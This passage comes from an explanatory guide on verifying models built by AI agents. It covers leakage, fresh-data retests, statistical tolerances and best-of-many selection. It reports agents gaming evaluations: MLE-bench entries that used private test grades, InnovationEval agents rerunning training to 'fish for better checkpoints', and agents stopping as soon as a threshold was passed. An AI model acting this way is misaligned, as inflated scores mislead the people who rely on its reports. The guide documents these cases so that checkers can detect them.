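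The utility should therefore treat any score its agent sees during the work as a public score, even if the agent never saw the answers, and test the final model on a second hidden set. If the utility reuses the second set for later projects, that set will slowly become less reliable too, and the utility will eventually have to replace it with new examples.

### The MLE-bench leaderboard dispute

MLE-bench gives agents no score while they work, but the developers who run the benchmark prepare the hidden test sets, including the answers, on their own computers and can grade a submission with a single command. They can therefore feed the private grade back into the agent's search. A copy of the benchmark's instructions saved in May 2025 by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recommends at least three runs with different seeds but contains no rule about using grades this way.

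In *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*, the GitHub user hundredwz (2026) submitted results in February 2026 for LoongFlow, a system that develops programs by evolutionary search. Another user objected that LoongFlow graded every candidate program on the private answers and used the grades to decide which ones to develop further. The objector called this data leakage, said the team had already acknowledged doing it, and asked for a separate leaderboard for such systems. A third user pointed out that nobody can tell whether a team does the same if it doesn't publish its code.

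A maintainer replied that source code and full details of the method were not required, although the leaderboard showed whether code was available. The maintainer accepted the submission on 20 February.

A spring 2026 version of the leaderboard that Chan and colleagues started has a column headed "Known Leakage". The column has a tick for LoongFlow, which won medals in 62.7% of its attempts, and for Disarray, which had the highest rate at 77.8%. Disarray's developers had themselves reported using feedback from the test set, but hadn't published their code. The maintainers also moved both systems to a separate list, according to a critic who then checked the code and papers behind the other entries.

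The critic alleged that at least two systems still on the main list used private grades. One was Famou-Agent, whose best entry had the highest medal rate on the list, 64.4%. The critic said that Famou-Agent's public code graded each candidate on the private answers, added a bonus for a bronze, silver or gold medal, and used the total to guide the search.

Famou-Agent's team had said that the agent used "feedback solely from an independently partitioned validation set". The critic replied that no published code supported this, and that the team had emptied its repository in March, although earlier versions were still accessible. This doesn't prove the allegation, because the code in a public repository may differ from the code behind a leaderboard entry. A log of the actual runs would show whether the agent called the private grader.

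The critic's other example was KAPSO, which stops as soon as the private grader reports a medal, as its developers state in their paper. The grader's response doesn't guide the search, but it can still raise the medal rate a lot because a run can end on a lucky score. The effect is like counting only the best of several attempts, which doubled the o1-preview agent's medal rate in Chan and colleagues' tests. Someone using KAPSO on a new problem wouldn't have a private grader to signal when to stop.

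Of the 28 entries on the main list, the critic counted 15 with complete code, eight with partial material, and five with neither code nor a technical report. The critic argued that separating only the known cases punishes teams for being open, and proposed a single leaderboard listing each system's hardware, outside sources and use of test feedback. This would help readers only if teams answer honestly. The objector to LoongFlow had a good reason to want separate rankings, because a medal rate reached with private grades doesn't measure how well the system would do without them.

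The dispute also did not settle how much the private grades helped. The critic noted that the entries differed in hardware by a factor of up to seven, and that separating the effect of the hardware from that of the grades would require running the same system with and without the grades.

MLE-bench could keep the test answers on a central server and limit how often each team can submit, as Kaggle does. But a developer determined to grade submissions privately could still rebuild many of the answers from Kaggle's published training data.

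## Fresh data: testing on examples collected after the model was built

The utility can detect the crew-visits leak by saving the burst model's predictions in January, when the crew-visits column is still empty, and scoring them in December. A private test on the existing table can't reveal the leak because that column is already filled in.

Fresh data come from a later time or another place, or are written after the agent has finished. They can reveal faults that private held-out data share with the training data. The agent must still have no access to them. For example, another city's pipe records make a poor test if they have been online for years.

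There are several kinds of fresh data, and they expose different errors:

| Kind of fresh data | Example | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| New draw from the same source | Pipes from the same city and years that nobody had entered in the table | Adaptive overfitting, contamination, stolen answers |
| Later period | Next year's bursts | All of these, plus columns filled in after the outcome and patterns that no longer hold |
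| Another site | Pipes in another city | Dependence on local conditions or on how one city keeps its records |
| Newly written items | New questions for a model that answers questions | Test items in a base model's pretraining data |

Data from a later period is usually the best choice for testing a model that makes forecasts, and Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used such data to test their flight-delay models. A poor score on data from another site matters only if someone plans to use the model there or the agent claimed it would work there.

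### Splitting a drop into its parts

Models often do worse on fresh data, and the drop alone doesn't show why. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split it into three parts. Written for accuracy, their equation is

$$A_S - A_{S'} = \underbrace{(A_S - A_D)}_{\text{overfitting}} + \underbrace{(A_D - A_{D'})}_{\text{change in population}} + \underbrace{(A_{D'} - A_{S'})}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

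Here $S$ is the old test set and $S'$ is the fresh one. $D$ and $D'$ are the populations they came from, so $A_D$ is the accuracy the model would have if tested on the whole old population.

The overfitting part is large if the agent tuned its model to the old test set or trained on it. This part also includes luck in the old test cases. The change in population covers any systematic difference between old and new cases, and sampling error comes from which new cases the checker happened to collect.

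The drop caused by the crew-visits leak is an effect of the change in population. The burst model would score 0.80 on any number of old pipes, because the crew-visits column is filled in for all of them. Its score drops when the utility applies it to pipes for which the column is still empty. A checker who attributes a drop to "a different population" therefore hasn't ruled out leakage.

A checker can measure only the total drop. They can estimate the sampling error from the size of the fresh test set, but they can't separate the other two parts with only one model. Scoring a simple baseline on the same two sets helps. For the burst model, the baseline could rank pipes by age, oldest first. Nobody tuned that rule to the old test set, and the utility knows every pipe's age in January.

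Suppose the utility has 20,000 pipes, 400 of which burst each year. Two possible results are:

| | Old pipes (AUC) | New pipes (AUC) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harder year** | | | |
| Burst model | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Ranking by age | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| **Problem with the model** | | | |
| Burst model | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Ranking by age | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.01 |

In the harder year, both scores fall by about the same amount, so bursts were probably just harder to predict. In the other case, the baseline hardly changes, so nearly all of the drop is specific to the burst model. With 400 bursts, chance moves each AUC by roughly 0.015, which could explain the baseline's drop but not the model's.

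The baseline can't show whether the model overfitted, relied on a leak, or used a real pattern that the baseline ignores and that has since changed. The utility would have to look at the columns to find out.

### The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 replications

Recht and colleagues wanted to know whether a decade of competition on the same test images had led to overfitting. They built new test sets for two popular image-recognition benchmarks, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They took the images from the original sources and copied the original selection process as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, two of them filled the role of the student labellers.

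Every model they tested was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 images, the 95% margin of sampling error is at most about one point, so chance can't explain such a drop.

The order of the models hardly changed, however. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test images, the later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, each extra point on the old test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder and that adaptive overfitting was an unlikely explanation. They couldn't rule out overfitting that had affected every model about equally.

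They also tested simple older methods, and the results show a difficulty with using these as baselines. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a method based on random features fell 12.5 points, from 85.6% to 73.1%, while the best model's fell only 2.9 points, from 98.4% to 95.5%. Subtracting the baseline's drop from the best model's would give −9.6 points of overfitting, which makes no sense. Comparing error rates gives the opposite impression, because the baseline's less than doubled while the best model's nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%.

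Recht and colleagues suggest a scale that avoids this problem. Suppose that the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and that a model has a level of skill $s$. Under their assumptions, its accuracy is

$$A = \Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the new images are harder on average but vary just as much, $\Phi^{-1}(A)$ falls by the same amount for every model. For the random-features method, it falls by 0.45. For the best model, it also falls by 0.45, and for the other five CIFAR-10 models in the paper's main results, by between 0.42 and 0.47. A single increase in difficulty therefore accounts for nearly all of the differences between their drops. Recht and colleagues offer this only as a plausible model, but a checker can use the same scale to compare a strong model with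 a weak baseline. In the utility's harder year, the two drops come to 0.17 and 0.16.

### How matching made the new images harder

Recht and colleagues wanted the new ImageNet images to be as easy to classify as the old ones. To measure difficulty, they showed each candidate image to at least ten online workers and recorded its selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that it showed the named object. They then picked new images whose frequencies matched those of the old ones.

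The models' scores depended heavily on which new images were chosen. The matched set had an average selection frequency of 0.73, and models scored 11.8 points lower on it than on the old images. When Recht and colleagues instead chose the candidates with the highest selection frequencies, models scored 2.1 points higher than on the old images.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) identifies a flaw in the matching and explains it with two piles of coins, one rigged to always land heads and one fair. If every coin is flipped ten times, about one in a thousand of the fair coins will land heads all ten times. Keeping only those fair coins gives a set whose results match those of the rigged coins, but about half of their next flips will be tails.

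Something similar happened to the images. The ImageNet images had already passed a quality filter, while the candidates came from ordinary search results and were worse on average. If seven or eight of ten workers picked an image from each group, the candidate was more likely to have been lucky. Engstrom and colleagues describe this with a simple model in which the frequencies of the chosen images follow the mixture

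$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{old}} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{candidates}}$$

where $n$ is the number of workers per image, $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{candidates}}$ are the distributions of true frequencies in the two groups, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the shape of these distributions. In their illustration, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 2. With ten workers, 29% of the mixture would then still look like the unfiltered candidates. More workers reduce the bias but never quite remove it.

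To measure the real effect, they showed the old and new images to 40 workers each. The average frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new images were harder. After correcting for this, they estimated that only 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

The correction also weakens one of Recht and colleagues' arguments. Each extra point on the old ImageNet images now goes with 1.01 points on the new ones, with a margin of 0.09, so later models no longer clearly gain more on the new images than on the old. They don't gain less either, so their progress still looks real. The remaining 3.6-point drop in accuracy could reflect some overfitting, further differences between the images, or both.

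The utility could make the same mistake if it chose new pipes to match the old ones on a condition grade from a single quick inspection. It could avoid the problem by testing on every new pipe. If it has to match, it should have another inspector grade the chosen pipes again. Engstrom and colleagues ran a similar check on the workers' answers that Recht and colleagues had collected. They matched images using five workers' answers, compared the result with other workers' answers, and found that the first five had overstated the average frequency by 2 to 3 points.

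### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

In 2019 Facebook and several partners started a Kaggle contest to detect deepfakes, in this case videos in which software had swapped one person's face for another's. Entrants trained their models on more than 100,000 clips of paid actors. They then submitted their code, and the organisers ran it on 10,000 clips no entrant had seen.

According to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), the top model on the public test had an accuracy of 82.56%, and the top model on the unseen clips had 65.18%. These are different models, so the gap doesn't show how much either one's accuracy fell. The winner, by Selim Seferbekov, had ranked fourth on the public test, and the next four had ranked 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th.

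*The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) gives more useful numbers, because it reports scores for the same models on two kinds of unseen clip. Half of the 10,000 clips came from the organisers' own recordings, with people who appeared in no earlier set, and the other half came from the internet. The measure is log loss, which penalises confident wrong answers heavily. Lower is better, and a model that answers "50% likely to be fake" for every clip gets 0.693.

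| Model | Organisers' clips | Internet clips |
|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov (1st) | 0.198 | 0.661 |
| WM (2nd) | 0.179 | 0.681 |
| NTechLab (3rd) | 0.170 | 0.704 |

All three models did well on new people in the organisers' recordings, so they probably hadn't mainly memorised faces or been tuned to the public clips. On internet clips, two were barely better than the constant answer and NTechLab's was worse. Most of the drop in performance therefore seems to come from the change in population. The models were still of some use on internet clips, where the best AUC was 0.734, but their probabilities were badly off.

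The contest also shows that rankings may not stay as stable on fresh data as they did on ImageNet. Dolhansky and colleagues found that, across all submissions, models that did better on the organisers' clips also tended to do better on internet clips, but the order of the three in the table is exactly reversed. In a later contest, *DFGC 2021* (2021) found little correlation between detectors' scores on its own test set and on unseen datasets. A checker choosing between several good models should compare them on data like those they will be used on.

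Fakes also change as people invent new ways to make them. *ESDD 2026* (2025), the plan for a contest on faked environmental sounds, tested two detectors on sounds from types of generator that weren't in the training data. Both made notably more errors than on the validation set, where 90% of the samples came from familiar generators.

The organisers of a 2026 deepfake-detection contest used a second unseen test set to check for cheating. According to *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026), they released the public test set 24 hours before the deadline and allowed one submission. A team could still have labelled that set by hand and trained on it, so the organisers collected the top teams' code and weights and scored them on the second set. The ranking barely changed, so they didn't suspect any team of tuning to the public test. The stable ranking is good evidence that no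 single team cheated its way to the top, but weaker evidence against tuning by every team, which could lower all the scores on the second set without changing the order.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model to predict sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model before outsiders had published a large test of it.

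Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, they report an AUC of 0.63, substantially worse than the AUC Epic reported. AUCs at other hospitals ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

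Part of the gap may come from the labels. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise. If a developer and a checker define the outcome differently, their scores can differ even on the same patients. The equation for splitting a drop assumes that both scores measure the same thing, so a checker should first confirm that they do.

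Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, using predictions the model made during normal care. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests.

The old version kept running in the background without showing its alerts to staff, so the researchers could score both versions on the same patients. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new one beat it in all four systems. The old version had scored 0.63 in 2021, so some of the difference between that score and the new version's scores must come from the patients, the labels or the way of scoring, rather than from the new model.

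Each health system tuned the new version on its own past records and then tested it on a later period, so the results don't show how it would do at a hospital where it hadn't been tuned. Even with this tuning, the sites differed a lot. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and the cut-off that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another. At these cut-offs, only 13% to 26% of the flagged visits involved sepsis. A hospital that copied another's cut-off could miss many cases or get far too many alerts.

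The study also left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic doesn't consider the scores reliable at that point. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, and the AUC doesn't measure how useful the model is for them.

### Writing a matched new test

Test questions that have been online for years may be in a language model's pretraining data. If the test consists of questions that somebody has to invent, a checker can have people write new ones instead of waiting for new data. The new questions have to match the old ones in style and difficulty, or a lower score could mean only that the new ones are harder.

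In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a new set of school maths problems designed to match the widely used GSM8k. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and several model families did worse on them at almost every size.

An imperfect match between the old and new problems could also have caused the drop, so Zhang and colleagues measured how likely each model was to generate the old problems word for word. Models that were more likely to do so tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. This supports the idea that some models had partly memorised the old test, though it leaves much of the variation unexplained.

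Changing existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) altered the numbers in GSM8k problems and counted how often models made reasoning errors. For the mildest changes, the gap between altered and original problems was 6% for Gemma 2 2B, 4% for Mistral 7B, and about 1% for GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B. Two other models had a gap of −2%, meaning they did slightly better on the altered problems. Since the altered problems were not harder for every model, contamination is a plausible explanation for the larger gaps. But a model that has memorised the steps of a solution may still solve the problem with new numbers, so this method can miss contamination that a new question would expose.

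*ConStat* (2024) turns comparisons of this kind into a statistical test for contamination. On several popular benchmarks, it found significant signs of contamination in models from the Qwen and Yi families.

A checker can use the same approach for a model that an agent has built on top of a language model. Suppose the utility's agent trains a language model to sort customers' messages by urgency, and reports 92% accuracy on a public set of messages. The utility has its staff write 1,000 new messages in the same style, and the model gets 84%. The utility then scores the original language model, without the agent's training, on both sets:

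- If it gets 75% on the old messages and 74% on the new ones, the new messages are probably not much harder. The agent's training is the likely cause of the drop, perhaps because the public messages were in its training data.
- If it falls from 75% to 67%, the new messages may be harder, or the old ones may have been in the pretraining data. To tell these apart, the utility could ask people to sort both sets, since they haven't memorised either.

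### Leaks, late labels and repeated use

Fresh data can contain the same leak as the old data if the utility collects them in the same way. Suppose it waits until December, exports that year's table with its usual program, and only then runs the burst model. By then, crews have filled in the crew-visits column for the new bursts, and the model gets 0.80 again. To avoid this, the utility has to save the inputs or the predictions before it knows the outcomes.

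The utility also has to wait for those outcomes. A burst model needs a full year of them, because testing it on only the first three months would mostly measure how well it predicts winter bursts. By then, the agent may have built several newer versions. The utility can score a version on older data while it waits, as long as it treats the result as provisional.

During the wait, people may act on the predictions and change the outcomes. If the utility replaces the 100 pipes with the highest predicted risk, those pipes won't burst, and the model will seem wrong about them. In hospitals, acting on a prediction can instead make it look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered certain tests and antibiotics, which an alert could prompt them to do. The share of patients with sepsis didn't change noticeably after the switch to the new version, so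 the effect was probably small. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts. The utility, by contrast, could leave the predictions unused for a year, or replace only a random half of the high-risk pipes and score the model on the rest.

A good model can score worse on fresh data because conditions have changed. A severe drought, for example, might shift the soil and break pipes that had been safe for decades. The lower score would contradict a claim of "AUC 0.80 next year" but not one of "AUC 0.80 on pipes from 2020 to 2025". If the age-based ranking also scores worse, the utility has some evidence that the year was unusual, but it still shouldn't rely on the model while those conditions last.

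Finally, the new pipes become validation data once the utility tells the agent its score on them and asks for a better model. Published test questions have a similar problem, because they can end up in the pretraining data of later language models. Zhang and colleagues' questions were new to the models they tested, but could be in the training data of any model trained after the questions were published. The utility can run several final tests on fresh data by dividing the new pipes into groups and using a different group for each test.

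## How large a difference counts as a failed check

Suppose the utility retrains the burst model and gets an AUC of 0.79 instead of the reported 0.80, or tests it on next year's pipes and gets 0.78. Neither result shows that anything is wrong, because retraining or retesting seldom gives exactly the same score, even when the reported one was accurate. To call a difference a failure, the utility has to know how much the score would vary if the agent's claim were true.

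### Where the variation comes from

In a rerun, the random seed usually causes most of the variation, because it sets a neural network's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Fixing the seed reduces it, but small differences often remain because a graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel and may not add them in the same order each time. The order can change the total because of rounding. With three significant digits, for example, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down each time, but adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds up to 1,010. A different version of a software package can also change the order of the arithmetic or a default setting.

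Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes agents that spent days trying to train a small language model in fewer steps. In 42 runs, the agents found on their own that the same code with the same seed gave slightly different results. These differences were much smaller than the differences between seeds, so an agent could detect smaller improvements by comparing two versions of the code on the same seed.

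A retest score varies because the test contains a limited number of cases. A language model that chooses its words partly at random also gives varying answers to the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this second kind of variation is typically larger than the first. A checker can reduce it by asking each question several times and averaging the scores.

Asking the agent to do the whole job again adds much more variation, since it may choose different columns or a different type of model. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) measured this on four scientific tasks by repeating runs of 432 agent configurations, which varied in settings such as instructions, time limit and underlying language model. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeats of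 the same configuration. Only one of the four tasks required the agent to train a model, so the share could be quite different for model-building in general. But Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also found that repeated agent runs with the same setup gave different results on their flight-delay task.

For the burst model, suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 0.015 between seeds, 0.015 between samples of pipes, and 0.03 between the agent's attempts at the job, apart from the effect of seeds. The reported score and the new one both contain luck, so their variances add:

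| What the utility repeats | Standard deviation of the difference from the reported AUC |
|---|---|
| Scores the same weights on the same pipes | 0 |
| Retrains the same code with a new seed, same pipes | 0.021 |
| Scores the same weights on new pipes | 0.021 |
| Has the agent do the whole job again, same pipes | 0.047 |

If the agent builds a second model that scores 0.74, that doesn't contradict the first report, because the first model may still score 0.80. The difference does matter if the utility plans to have the agent build a new model every year, or if someone is comparing agents. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which analysed 60,000 agent runs, found that the small improvements many papers claim from single runs often fall within the natural variation between runs.

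### Standard errors and the size of the test

For accuracy, the checker can calculate the variation in a retest directly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test questions as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. If the model gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions right, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

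At 85% accuracy on 500 examples, this is $\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15 / 500} \approx 0.016$, or 1.6 percentage points. Now suppose the same model gets 82% on 500 new examples. Both scores have a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{1.6^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 2.3 \text{ points}$$

The 3-point drop is therefore only 1.3 standard errors. If the model were equally good on both populations, chance alone would produce a drop at least this large about 9% of the time.

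The usual threshold is 1.96 standard errors, which chance exceeds in one direction or the other 5% of the time. Here that means a difference of about 4.4 points. With 500 examples in each test, a real 3-point drop would cross this threshold only about a quarter of the time, so the test has a power of roughly 25%. To detect a true difference $d$ with 80% power, each test needs about

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2} \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

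examples. The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms, and the 0.84 sets the power. For a 3-point drop from 85%, this gives $16 \times 0.1275 / 0.0009$, or about 2,270 examples per test. Allowing for the slightly larger variance at 82% accuracy raises the number to about 2,400. Detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many examples.

Enlarging only the new test isn't enough to detect a 3-point drop with 80% power. That requires the difference between the two scores to have a standard error of about 1.1 points. If the agent's score came from 500 examples, the standard error stays above 1.6 points however many new examples the utility collects.

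These formulas assume that the examples are independent, but pipes in the same street may burst together. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Miller found that allowing for questions that shared a passage raised the standard error for one of Anthropic's models from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

### Scoring two models on the same examples

The utility may also want to compare two models, such as the weights that the agent delivered and a model retrained from the agent's code. It can score both on the same 500 examples, so that a hard set of examples lowers both scores and mostly cancels out of the difference. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

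$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B\,r}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual examples.

Suppose both models are right on 400 examples and both are wrong on 65. Only the delivered model is right on another 25, and only the retrained model is right on the remaining 10. Their accuracies are again 85% and 82%, but all the evidence of a difference comes from the 35 examples where only one model is right. The correlation between their results is about 0.75, and the standard error of the difference falls to 1.2 points. The same 3-point gap is now 2.6 standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce. At this level of agreement, about 600 shared examples give 80% power, compared with more than 2,000 per test when the two tests use different examples.

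This helps a checker compare how much a model's and a baseline's scores drop on new data, since the checker can score both on the same old pipes and the same new ones, but it doesn't help when the checker scores only one model on old and new data, because the two sets contain different examples.

### The best of several runs

An agent that makes several runs and reports the best one gives a score that will probably fall when someone repeats the work. If the scores of $k$ independent runs follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the best one is on average

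$$\mu + c_k\,\sigma$$

where $c_k$ is about 0.85 for three runs, 1.54 for ten and 2.75 for 200. With a standard deviation of 0.015 between seeds, the best of 200 is about 0.04 above average. That is how a method that typically gives an AUC of 0.76 can produce a reported 0.80.

How far the score falls depends on what the checker repeats. Retraining with a new seed gives 0.76 on average, so the winner's whole lead disappears. Retesting the winning weights on new pipes removes only the part of the lead that came from luck in the test cases. If half of the variance between runs reflects real differences between the trained models, the winner keeps about half its lead on average and scores about 0.78.

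*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports this kind of selection in InnovationEval, an evaluation by the research organisation Epoch AI in which agents submitted the best of many near-identical training runs. Epoch gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to agents based on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and asked them to invent a technique for improving a language model after its initial training. It then compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique that human researchers had published but neither model had seen.

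Both agents started repeating runs when they had trouble making progress, and their transcripts show they knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model).

Epoch excluded the gains from these reruns. Fable 5's technique had produced no real improvement. On a generous assessment, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gains, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and counted only the permitted part of Sol's method, it achieved 15% of SDPO's gains. The difference between 35% and 15% therefore doesn't measure the effect of the reruns.

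Epoch was right to exclude these gains because the agents' task was to find a better technique. If the task had been to produce the best possible weights, the agents could legitimately have trained many times and kept the best result, as long as they disclosed it and someone tested the chosen weights on new data. To test a claim about a technique, a checker can train the new method and the baseline on the same number of fresh seeds and compare the averages.

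### The NanoGPT speedrun's rule for records

Some communities that compete over small improvements require repeated runs before they accept a record. One example is the NanoGPT speedrun, in which participants try to train a small language model to a target level of performance as fast as possible on eight H100 processors. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that as of April 2026, four recent contributions to the speedrun were credited to AI agents.

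The target is a validation loss of 3.28 or lower. Loss measures how poorly the model predicts the text, in units called nats. Because the loss varies between runs, a single run at 3.279 is little evidence that a method meets the target on average. The rules in *modded nanogpt*, the project's documentation, require enough training logs to show that the average loss is at most 3.28, with a significance level of p < 0.01. This means that if a method's true average were exactly 3.28, results as good as those submitted would have to occur less than 1% of the time.

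Measured speed also depends on the conditions. *modded nanogpt* lists one record at 2.933 minutes, then at 2.997 after the rules changed, and then at 3.014 when it was timed again. An entrant who claimed a two-second improvement over the first figure would have to rerun the old record under the current conditions for a fair comparison.

Prime Intellect used a similar rule for its agents, on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. To claim a record, an agent had to train its method eight times on fixed seeds that it couldn't change. A program that it couldn't edit accepted the claim only if the average loss was below 3.27859. For $n$ runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, such a threshold has the form

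$$T = 3.28 - z\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Prime Intellect chose the margin so that a method whose true average is 3.28 would pass by luck about once in 1,000 attempts ($z = 3.09$). With eight runs, this margin implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 between runs.

The strict threshold also rejects some methods that do reach the target. A method with a true average of 3.2786 passes only about half the time, and it would need an average of about 3.2782 to pass 80% of the time. The community had accepted Prime Intellect's own starting point at 3,250 training steps, but it needed 3,290 to pass the stricter test.

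Prime Intellect fixed the number of runs because agents in earlier experiments had abused the number of samples to pass the test. An agent that can keep adding runs and stop as soon as the average looks good enough gets many chances to pass by luck. But fixing the number of runs doesn't limit how many methods the agent can submit. If it submits 100 methods that all have a true average of 3.28, the chance that at least one passes is about 10%.

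The rules of OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest required a new record to beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats, and entrants had to support the claim with repeated runs at p < 0.01. Without a minimum, anyone with enough computing power could run a method often enough to establish a real but trivial gain.

Repeated runs are easiest to require when each run takes little compute. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* scored each agent-written program for a small image-recognition task over 200 runs, which makes the standard error of the average about 14 times smaller than the standard deviation between single runs. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes a NanoGPT entrant who used fewer runs. The entrant dropped about a third of the ideas after a single run and tested most of the rest with eight.

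### Fixing the tolerance before the check

Before seeing the new score, the utility should write down the metric, the number of retrainings, the seeds and the largest shortfall it will accept. If it waits, it can easily find a reason to accept a drop of any size.

The utility has to measure normal variation before it can choose a sensible tolerance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a method that includes a null test, in which the checker compares two samples from the same model and should find no real difference. The original method also used positive controls, which are cases with a known difference that the check should detect. For the burst model, the utility could rerun the unchanged training code with several seeds as a null test, then remove the soil-type columns as a positive control and confirm that the check detects the difference.

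Measuring the variation is safer than trusting a published standard error. The same paper cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If a standard error is half its true size, a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time will give them about a third of the time.

Now suppose the agent reports 0.80 and the utility retrains the code with new seeds, again with a standard deviation of 0.015. It scores every model on the same pipes as the agent did. A false alarm occurs if the agent honestly reported a single run but the check fails. A missed failure occurs if the agent reported the best of 200 runs of a method that typically gives 0.76, and the check passes. The rates depend on the tolerance and on how many retrained models the utility averages:

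| Largest accepted shortfall | False alarms, one retraining | Missed failures, one retraining | False alarms, five retrainings | Missed failures, five retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 32% | 2% | 27% | under 1% |
| 0.02 | 17% | 9% | 11% | under 1% |
| 0.03 | 8% | 25% | 3% | 7% |
| 0.04 | 3% | 50% | 1% | 50% |

With one retraining, the utility has to accept either many false alarms or many missed failures. Five retrainings with a tolerance of 0.03 keep both fairly low. The last row corresponds to the 5% margin that Kim and colleagues used in their reproduction tests. That margin would miss half of these failures even with five retrainings, because 0.76 is exactly at the edge of the accepted range.

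Even a low false-alarm rate can add up. If the utility checks 100 models, retraining each five times with a tolerance of 0.03, and ten of the reported scores are the best of 200 runs, it will catch about nine of those ten and wrongly fail about three of the other 90. A failed check is therefore a good reason to look at the log of all runs before accusing the agent.

The utility also shouldn't repeat a failed check until it passes. With five new seeds each time, a bad report that has a 7% chance of passing a single check has a 19% chance of passing at least one of three. If the utility wants a second round, it should decide that in advance and average the results of both rounds.

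A model may be worse than reported even if a check finds no significant drop. In the retest with 500 old and 500 new examples, the 95% confidence interval for the 3-point drop runs from a gain of 1.4 points to a loss of 7.4. If the utility can tolerate a loss of up to 5 points, this result is inconclusive, since the true loss could be above or below that limit. The utility could pass a model if the whole interval is below 5 points, fail it if the whole interval is above, and otherwise collect more examples. If more examples aren't available, the utility has to decide whether to use the model without knowing whether the true loss exceeds the limit.

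## Models that pass every retest but were built against the rules

If the agent trained the burst model on the forbidden complaint records, the model can still pass every rerun and every retest. It predicts bursts as well as the agent claimed, but the utility may be unable to use it.

Whether a model works on new cases and whether the agent built it as instructed are separate questions. A retest can answer only whether the model works, because its score depends on nothing but predictions and outcomes:

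$$\text{score} = m(\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_n;\; y_1, \dots, y_n)$$

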